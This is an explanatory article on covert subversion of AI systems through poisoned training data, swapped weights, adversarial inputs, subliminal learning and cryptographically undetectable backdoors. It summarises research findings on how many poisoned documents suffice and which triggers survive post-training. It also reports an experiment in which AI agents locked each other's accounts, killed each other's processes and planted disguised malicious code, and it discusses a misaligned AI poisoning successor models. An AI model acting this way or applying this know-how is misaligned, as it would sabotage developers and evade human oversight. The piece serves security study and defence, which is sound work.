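# Covert subversion of a rival AI through poisoned data, backdoors and adversarial inputs

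## What is covert subversion of a rival AI?

Covert subversion of a rival AI means secretly changing the system's goals, competence or behaviour while leaving it running. The attacker may be a state, a company, a single employee or, in principle, another AI.

Suppose two AI systems buy advanced chips for different countries, and there are too few chips for both. The first system gains access to the purchase records that engineers use to retrain the second every month. It changes a small share of them so that waiting to buy appears to have worked in cases where it did not. The next version of the second system still writes its reports and passes its owners' tests, but it waits a little too often, and the first country gets more of the chips. Nobody has stolen the second system or switched it off, and its owners will probably blame the chip shortage.

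Here the attacker made the rival system worse at its job. Other changes to the same records might have taught that system to favour the first country's interests outright. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on defending AI systems against tampering, uses "model sabotage" for degrading a model and "model subversion" only for planting behaviour that serves the attacker. The wider sense of subversion covers both, since an attacker can use the same methods for either.

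### How training works, and where an outsider can reach it

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. The most advanced models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers using the weights, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). A model with different weights would give a different answer to the same question.

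Developers do not set the weights by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs the model over an enormous collection of text and code, has it predict each next token, and measures the error, which engineers call the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as that weight w rises, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Every document in the collection contributes some of the steps, which is why the data offers a way in: an attacker who gets documents into the collection never touches the weights and still has a hand in where they end up. There is also no line of code for the victim to find afterwards. A programmer can read ordinary software for an instruction that should not be there, but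 a behaviour learned from poisoned data sits spread across the weights with everything else the model learned.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers turn it into a useful assistant or agent in post-training, which has two main parts. Fine-tuning repeats the pretraining procedure on a much smaller set of worked examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers increasingly look to post-training to improve capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name.

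Outsiders can poison pretraining data more easily than post-training data. Much pretraining text comes from public sources, so an attacker can plant material there without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot know whether the planted text will survive the developer's filters, enter the training run or have the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, and poisoning it usually takes an insider or a break-in. Someone who gains access can study the filters first, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less strictly than public data. Outsiders could still influence post-training at developers that train on users' ratings of answers, because a group of users acting together could skew those ratings.

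Data poisoning is one of three ways to change a rival AI's behaviour. Another is to alter the model's weights directly, which requires access to the computers that store them. Banerjee and Aarne worry little about crude damage such as random noise, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and log the loss at each one, so a sudden jump would stand out. They worry more that an attacker will train a corrupted version elsewhere and swap it for the real one. To detect a swap, they favour a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if any number in the file changes, though this only helps if the owner runs the check. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suspects in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that the leading companies do not yet reliably prevent swaps.

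The remaining route is an adversarial input, which is text, an image or another signal designed to make the model err or obey the attacker while it is in use. This doesn't change the model's weights or require access to its training or storage. The attacker only has to put the input somewhere the model will process it, such as a web page or an email.

### How it differs from theft, shutdown and destruction

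Information security has long distinguished between confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and systems unaltered) and availability (keeping them working). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and bombing a data centre or otherwise knocking it offline breaches availability. Poisoned data and tampered weights breach integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne argue has had the least attention of the three. They say this is partly because companies lose revenue and customers as soon as an outage happens, so they already spend money on preventing outages.

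An adversarial input fits the scheme less neatly, because the stored model stays exactly as its owner left it and only its conduct changes.

| Attack | What the victim notices | How long the effect lasts | What the victim keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Possibly nothing | For good, since nobody can recall a copy | An unaltered model, no longer exclusive |
| Shutdown by cyberattack | An outage, at once | Until engineers restore service | Weights and data, unless the attacker also deleted them |
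| Physical destruction | Everything, at once | Until the owner rebuilds | Whatever copies it stored elsewhere |
| Poisoned training data | Perhaps a slightly disappointing model | Possibly the model's whole life, and longer if it helps train a successor | A running model with altered behaviour |
| Swapped weights | A mismatch, if anyone checks | Until the owner restores a clean copy | A running model that is not the one it trained |
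| Adversarial input | Odd conduct, if anyone is watching | Usually as long as the input stays in use | An unaltered model that has acted wrongly |

The last column is unusual because the owner keeps relying on a subverted model, so the damage grows with use. A victim of theft still has a sound model, though also a competitor, and a victim of destruction knows what is missing and can start replacing it. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate subversion with an invented scenario set in late 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of an American coding agent. The agent then writes subtle security flaws, but only when it detects signs that the software is American. (A hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears is called a backdoor.) The flaws are few enough to pass for the ordinary errors of AI-written code. The developer finds out nine months later, and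 by then every system that the agent helped to update is suspect. Much of the harm in the story is the work of rewriting code, because nobody can tell which code is safe.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and they rank attacks on AI projects by severity. Spying is the least severe, followed by theft of weights and covert degradation of training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes. They rank acts by how provocative they are, and by that measure theft and covert degradation may well belong together. They also note that degradation can go undetected because training runs vary and often disappoint for innocent reasons.

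### First strikes and the security dilemma

A first strike is an attack made before the rival has attacked, to gain or keep an advantage. An attacker that isn't greedy may still strike first because it expects to be attacked if it waits.

The standard account of that fear in international relations is the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave its modern statement in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, where he defines it as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. His example is the British navy. Britain depended on imports and needed a fleet that could keep the shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

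Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. He divided the second question into two parts: whether a dollar of defence can offset a dollar of attack, and whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow and reply. When striking first is better, a crisis becomes dangerous even between states that would both prefer peace, because each knows that the other is making the same calculation.

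A mistaken belief in the advantage of moving first is enough to set this going. In 1914 the continental armies thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and win quickly. They had already acted on that belief by the time trenches and machine guns showed it was wrong. Jervis adds that a state which can survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence of a threat, whereas a fragile one has to respond to the first ambiguous sign. He was writing about states with armies and fleets. Applying his terms to hidden changes in a model's training is an extrapolation, and it is harder than it looks because the target may not know it has been attacked, as a state generally would if the attack came from a fleet.

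### Who the attacker might be

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker. States are the most likely. They have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging sensitive technology, and the main thing deterring them is the risk of being caught. Insiders have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak, and the most senior insiders can often override security controls. Some insiders work for a foreign intelligence service, so the categories overlap. Terrorist groups have the motive but would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data. The fourth kind is a misaligned AI agent, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

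The list does not include rival companies. Banerjee and Aarne set aside financially motivated attackers in general, arguing that tampering with a model pays poorly compared with stealing it or demanding a ransom. That seems right for criminal gangs but less convincing for a competitor, who gains whenever a rival's product quietly gets worse, even if no one pays a ransom.

Forethought describes a similar threat model in a note it labels rough. The attacker is an outside power, an insider, a misaligned AI or some combination, and the worst outcome is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in a model to advance a particular actor's interests. Forethought argues that such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. A disloyal model could then help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. This condition is useful to watch. In August 2026 Anthropic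 reported signs that its models' improvement at automated research was speeding up, and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

In both these accounts, the misaligned AI mostly threatens its own developer, typically by tampering with the model that will replace it. Very little published work discusses one AI subverting a rival's AI, as in the chip-buying example. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 comes close. Among eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, it lists poisoning the training data of future models and, "somewhat more speculatively", sabotaging research inside other AI developers that use Claude. Anthropic found no sign of goals that would lead the model to do this. It reported anecdotally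 that its models tend in tests to view Anthropic more favourably than they view competing developers, though not to the point of being willing to sabotage those competitors.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, is entirely about war between AIs. Its writer, who signs as A. Nobody, predicts that the first sign of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, attacking another would be an advanced system failing for no apparent reason, and that researchers would mistake the failure for a malfunction. The writer admits that this is speculation. The attack in the essay is also the opposite of subversion, because it is a sudden, total takedown. The attacker must first locate every backup. Slow corruption would avoid much of that search, because the victim itself would copy the corruption into each new backup.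 The weakest step in the essay is the claim that once a single AGI prefers to strike first, every other must do the same. That holds only if striking first is an advantage. Jervis made the same objection to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who had assumed that it always is.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked one another. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model control of the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours the agents locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Every model tested was quick to treat the others' work as deliberate obstruction, when in fact the agents had conflicting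 orders. Jervis described a similar misreading between states. Of the runs with Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. The agents attacked accounts and running programs but did not tamper with training data or weights.

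## How can a rival's training data be poisoned, and how much poison is enough?

About 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model with 13 billion weights, and a model one-twentieth the size needs roughly as many. Planting a harmful action that survives post-training has taken far more, around half a million short documents in an October 2026 experiment. An outside attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, which discard most web pages.

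### Why a few documents can change a large model

With N clean documents and n poisoned ones, the average error that training minimises is

L = (N × L_clean + n × L_poison) / (N + n)

where L_clean and L_poison are the average errors on the clean and the poisoned documents. If N is 100 million and n is 250, the poison has almost no weight in the total, and it is natural to expect the clean text to drown it out.

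Clean training text doesn't undo the poisoning, because most of it has no bearing on the planted behaviour. Suppose an attacker wants a model to write nonsense whenever a certain odd word appears. When the model reaches that word in a poisoned document, it predicts ordinary prose. The next tokens are nonsense, so the error is large, and the training program shifts the weights to make nonsense slightly more likely after that word. About 400,000 clean documents follow before the next poisoned one. Any that contained the odd word followed by ordinary prose would push the weights back, but hardly any do, so most of the change survives and the next poisoned document adds to it.

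Poisoning is harder without a trigger. An attacker who wants a model to misstate the capital of France has to outweigh the many documents that contain the correct answer. In the chip-buying example, true purchase records in the same file likewise contradict the false ones. In such cases the poisoned share of the training data should matter much more.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the mathematics for a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of the training points in one class, shifts them by a trigger of strength α, and gives them the wrong label. Accuracy on clean points changes only in proportion to π², so for small π an ordinary accuracy test shows next to nothing. The trigger has to be stronger when there is less poison, and how much stronger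 depends on the type of learning:

- fixed features: α ∝ π^(−1/2)
- learned features: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

With a hundredth of the poison, a model with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong, while a model that forms its own features needs one only about three times as strong. Modern networks form their own features, which is much of why they are useful. Seddik and Seddik found the same advantage for the attacker in networks trained on small sets of images. Their theory only partly explains what happens in language models, though. It predicts that the trigger must get stronger as the share of poison falls, but in the largest experiment on language models the same trigger kept working.

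### A number of documents or a percentage?

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter (weight), so a model with 13 billion parameters would be trained on 260 billion tokens, and the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them.

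Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, so a backdoored model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first.

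Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. For that model, which has 13 billion parameters, the attack used about 600 times less text than it would if an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

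The pattern held for other behaviours. The team resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples still determined success when they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

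The figure of 250 is specific to one behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was higher. The clean examples helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. With too few of them, the model misbehaved more widely and was easy to catch.

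Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training.

### Does the backdoor survive post-training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the whole process from poisoned web text to working agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program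 without altering the model again.

They compared a trigger of rare characters with one made of ordinary text. The attacker has to place the rare characters somewhere the agent will read them, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own staff would supply by using the agent on their machines. It worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. The ordinary trigger is more worrying as a way to subvert a chosen rival, because the attacker needs no access to the victim after the poison is in place, and the backdoor stays inactive for nearly everyone else.

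In the 4-billion model the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7% of requests and the rare one on 10.5%. Those figures count a request as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues defend this measure on the ground that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single try the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. (Repetition also gives the owner more chances to notice a strange command.)

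Post-training did very little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoning also did not reduce general ability. After pretraining, poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The post-trained models never issued the planted command on a set of ordinary command-line requests.

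The form of the poison mattered a great deal. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact, while sample conversations that showed an assistant following the rule produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief. Plain prose is also harder to filter out than a suspicious conversation.

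Smaller doses were much less effective. All the results below are for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The first three rows are single training runs, and the last two are averages of three runs.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of data | Trigger | Success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | Ordinary | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Rare | 1.4% |
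| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | Rare | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | Rare | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | Ordinary | 92.7% |

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in four runs with smaller models and saw no effect there either. This contradicts Souly and colleagues less than it seems to, because Hu's documents were much shorter, about 200 tokens against 1,680. The fairer comparison, by total tokens, is with 2,500 of Hu's documents, which had a faint effect at best. A backdoor that must survive post-training and trigger a specific action seems to need much more poison than one that only has to produce gibberish in a model that has only been pretrained.

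Researchers do not yet know how the number of poisoned documents needed for this kind of backdoor grows with the training data. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for all three model sizes in their main runs, so those runs cannot show whether the attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share would be 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of this length, whereas a fixed number would still be half a million.

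### Would the planted text reach the training set?

These experimenters put the poison into the training data themselves. An ordinary web user cannot, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would get there. They didn't post anything on real sites. They took archived pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that many developers train on, replaced real comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the filters of an open training collection called Dolma 3. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

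0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (text extraction keeps the comment) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013

So about one page in 750 would carry the planted comment into the training set. That is a larger share of documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try posting on between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 poisoned ones, which they consider feasible with automation.

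This figure may be too high because it includes pages without comment sections, which an attacker could skip. About 4% of pages with comments make it through, so an attacker would need roughly 6,300 successful comments to place 250 documents, and around 13 million to place the half a million documents in the agent experiment. Both figures assume that the sites' spam protection fails, which nobody tested.

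In another respect, the estimate overstates what the attacker could achieve, because it treats a page with one planted comment as equal to one of the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. The comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of the study's documents.

Some ways of planting poison failed completely. Advertisements appear on many pages, but crawlers usually don't save their text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. The gibberish poison, which needed only 250 documents, is therefore one of the easiest to remove before training.

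Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing small amounts of trigger-free text that praised one brand over its competitor. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap almost disappeared, at 54.0% compared with 51.3%. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones.

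Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. After post-training, success with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, which resemble the sample conversations that barely survived in the agent experiment. But the two studies also differ in behaviour, model size and method of measurement, so we can't safely extend either trend to frontier models, which are at least ten times larger than any model tested here.

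The behaviours are also simple, since gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are all easy to specify in a document. Hu and colleagues did not show that poison could make an agent devise its own harmful commands to suit the situation, or write subtle flaws tailored to each program it edits. Banerjee and Aarne think it unclear whether pretraining poison can create a sophisticated secret loyalty, since that may take more precise control than an outsider has. However, when developers publish their data and filters, an outsider's poison is more likely to get through, because the attacker can run the same filters first and keep only the text that passes.

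### Subliminal learning

A company whose rival trains on its model's answers doesn't have to get poisoned data past web filters in the same way. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Developers use it to pass on useful abilities cheaply, but it can also pass on other traits.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy developed a preference for owls, although nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned them.

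This happens partly because the teacher and student began with the same weights. The teacher is the original model plus a small change that gave it the trait. Training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, tends to move the student's weights in the same direction. That change affects what the model says about animals as well as numbers, so the student picks up the teacher's preference along with its number habits.

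Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues showed in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that a backdoor can pass the same way. They trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained student models on number lists generated by the teachers, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on prompts with male names.

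Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry far more information than the finished text. With finished text alone, one student needed 50 times as many examples, 4.5 million, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. A competitor that can see only a model's answers also has only finished text to train on.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student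 model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 0.9% under a different one.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights, so "artifact" is too strong a word. But their model had only 160 million parameters, and the fragility that Nief and colleagues found would matter to any attacker who cannot choose how the victim trains.

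### When a competitor trains on your outputs

Competing companies usually start from different base models, and the number lists transmit much less between such models. Dubiński and colleagues took a teacher model that was good at counting letters and trained a student from a different model family on its answers. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer in either direction between the Qwen and OLMo model families.

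Other experiments found weak transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student from the teacher's own family named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student trained on the same million number lists did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, so a shared starting point is not necessary. In most of their number-list tests, though, transfer was far weaker without one.

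Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers, as in an attack called Phantom Transfer. They also seem to pass more easily through a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on an animal preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, all with compatible ways of splitting text into tokens. Much of the effect probably came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, because removing those names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer in related tests. A victim that knew which trait to look for could also remove them.

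None of these experiments involved competing companies, so applying them to rivals is an extrapolation. Still, a company that trains on a competitor's answers lets the competitor write part of its training data. The competitor could put ordinary poison in those answers, such as prose stating a false rule, or hope that a subliminal trait is passed on. Unlike someone posting comments on the web, it would also know that its text had a good chance of being used.

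A company would be most exposed if it built its product on a rival's openly released weights and then trained it further on the outputs of a model the rival had made from the same weights. Subliminal transfer has been strongest when the teacher and student models share a starting point in this way. A company with its own base model would be at less risk from number lists, but its model could still learn from poisoned text written in plain language.

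## Can a planted backdoor be proved impossible to detect?

A planted backdoor can be proved impossible to detect if the attacker controls the training and certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers every kind of classifier if the victim can only query the model. Proofs that hold even when the victim can read all the weights cover only a few special kinds of model, and none covers a large language model trained in the ordinary way.

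The poisoned models in the experiments above passed the researchers' tests, but a better test might have caught them. For years, one team would publish a backdoor attack, another would publish a detector, and a third would publish an attack that evaded the detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used methods from cryptography, where a single proof can rule out detection by any feasible test, including tests that nobody has thought of yet.

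### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. An honest firm runs a training program, Train, and delivers a classifier h that answers +1 or −1 to each application x. A dishonest firm runs two programs of its own:

- Backdoor trains a classifier h̃ and also produces a secret key, bk.
- Activate takes any application x and the key, and returns a slightly altered application x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

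"Slightly" means the distance between x and x′ stays below a fixed bound. For a fee, the firm could then tell rejected applicants how to get approved by making a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can tell h̃ from h. Let D be any inspection program that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

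advantage = | Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] |

An inspector who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. Cryptographers call the two kinds of model computationally indistinguishable if every inspector that runs in polynomial time has only a negligible advantage. An inspector runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power.

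Detection depends heavily on how much the inspector can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it escapes every efficient inspector who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it also escapes those with the model's full description, including every weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if someone who has watched the attacker use it many times still cannot use it on a new input. Without this property, an attacker who uses the backdoor even once risks enabling the victim or a third party to use it too.

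These definitions are also hard for an attacker to meet. A model with a black-box undetectable backdoor has to behave like a clean one on every input a tester could feasibly find. The company-name trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents fails this standard, because a tester could work through a list of company names. The chip-buying system that waits a little too often also fails, because comparing it with a clean version on ordinary inputs would reveal the fault. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning in general will fail the white-box standard, because existing detectors can pick up the statistical traces it leaves.

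### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

The simplest construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The signer keeps a signing key private and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the signing key, even after seeing many genuine signatures.

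As a toy example, divide the loan application into three parts: the applicant's details w, a single bit y that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a string σ made up of digits that hardly matter. The backdoored model follows this rule:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output the answer that y encodes.
- Otherwise, output whatever the clean model h would output.

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. An honest applicant's digits will not happen to form a valid signature, so the model gives that applicant the same result as h.

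Suppose the signature scheme has 128-bit security, so forging a signature takes around 2^128 steps. A test input with random digits in σ then has at most about a 2^−128 chance of activating the backdoor, or one in 3 × 10^38. A tester running a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of finding it. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because finding any input on which h̃ and h disagree would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler version that replaces the signature with n parity checks, which a given input passes with probability 2^−n. But anyone who reads those checks can work out how to pass them. The signature version is non-replicable because the model contains only the public verification key.

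Reading the model would still expose the backdoor, because the model has to contain a procedure for checking signatures, which a loan classifier doesn't otherwise need. An inspector who found the procedure would know the backdoor was there but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can do the checking. They think this network might pass for part of a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that.

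This construction therefore suits an attacker whose victim uses the model over the internet without holding the weights. The attacker needs white-box undetectability against a company that runs its own models, because the company can look inside them.

### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability for a method called Random Fourier Features, which trains a network with a single hidden layer:

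h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The training program draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and never changes them. It trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker runs the same program on the same data and changes only how it draws the gᵢ. Having picked a secret vector bk, the attacker draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·bk falls very close to a half-integer, such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. Adding bk to any input then turns every cosine's angle by an odd number of half-turns:

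cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + bk) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total changes sign and the answer flips.

An inspector with the full model can see all the gᵢ. Without a backdoor, they form a round cloud of points in many dimensions. A backdoor separates the cloud into thin parallel layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes, but these are visible only along the secret direction. Deciding whether such layers exist amounts to the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem. In 2021 Joan Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm for CLWE would yield a fast quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of lattice problem being hard to solve.

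A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The attacker draws the random weights with slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting the extra variance is the Sparse PCA problem, which is presumed hard because of the planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph. This guarantee is weaker than the one based on CLWE. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) points out that the inspector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

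In both constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random number generator. A bank could demand proof that the firm ran the right program on the right data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the bank also supplied or checked the random numbers. The backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees an input both before and after activation can subtract one version from the other to get the key.

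Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the CLWE version with ordinary Python libraries. Their main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, with the secret spread over ten of the inputs. It was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key flipped 86.9% of the model's answers at first, and at least 99.8% after they changed one setting. Six statistical tests found no difference from a clean model. The experiment shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic software, but it is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The hardness results apply only as the dimensions grow, and Collins and colleagues warn against assuming that their small models are large enough. They also didn't test against an inspector who adapts each query to earlier answers.

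An undetectable backdoor can still be nearly useless to its owner. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) introduces a measure called backdoor strength, which compares what the key holder can do with what the best efficient outsider can do. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder a power that no outsider has. The 2022 CLWE backdoor has a strength below 1, so an outsider can find better manipulated inputs without the key than the owner can with it. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

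The figures from Collins and colleagues fit this. A made-up key flipped 48.9% of their model's answers, so an outsider who can query the model would need about two made-up keys, on average, to flip a given answer. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the real key needs a far smaller change to the input than a naturally occurring adversarial input does. Goldwasser's proof of undetectability still holds, but an attacker would gain little by planting this backdoor in a rival's model, since anyone can already manipulate such a model at least as well.

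### Obfuscated models and modern image classifiers

In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. The researchers convert the network into a logic circuit, add the backdoor, scramble the circuit and convert it back into a network.

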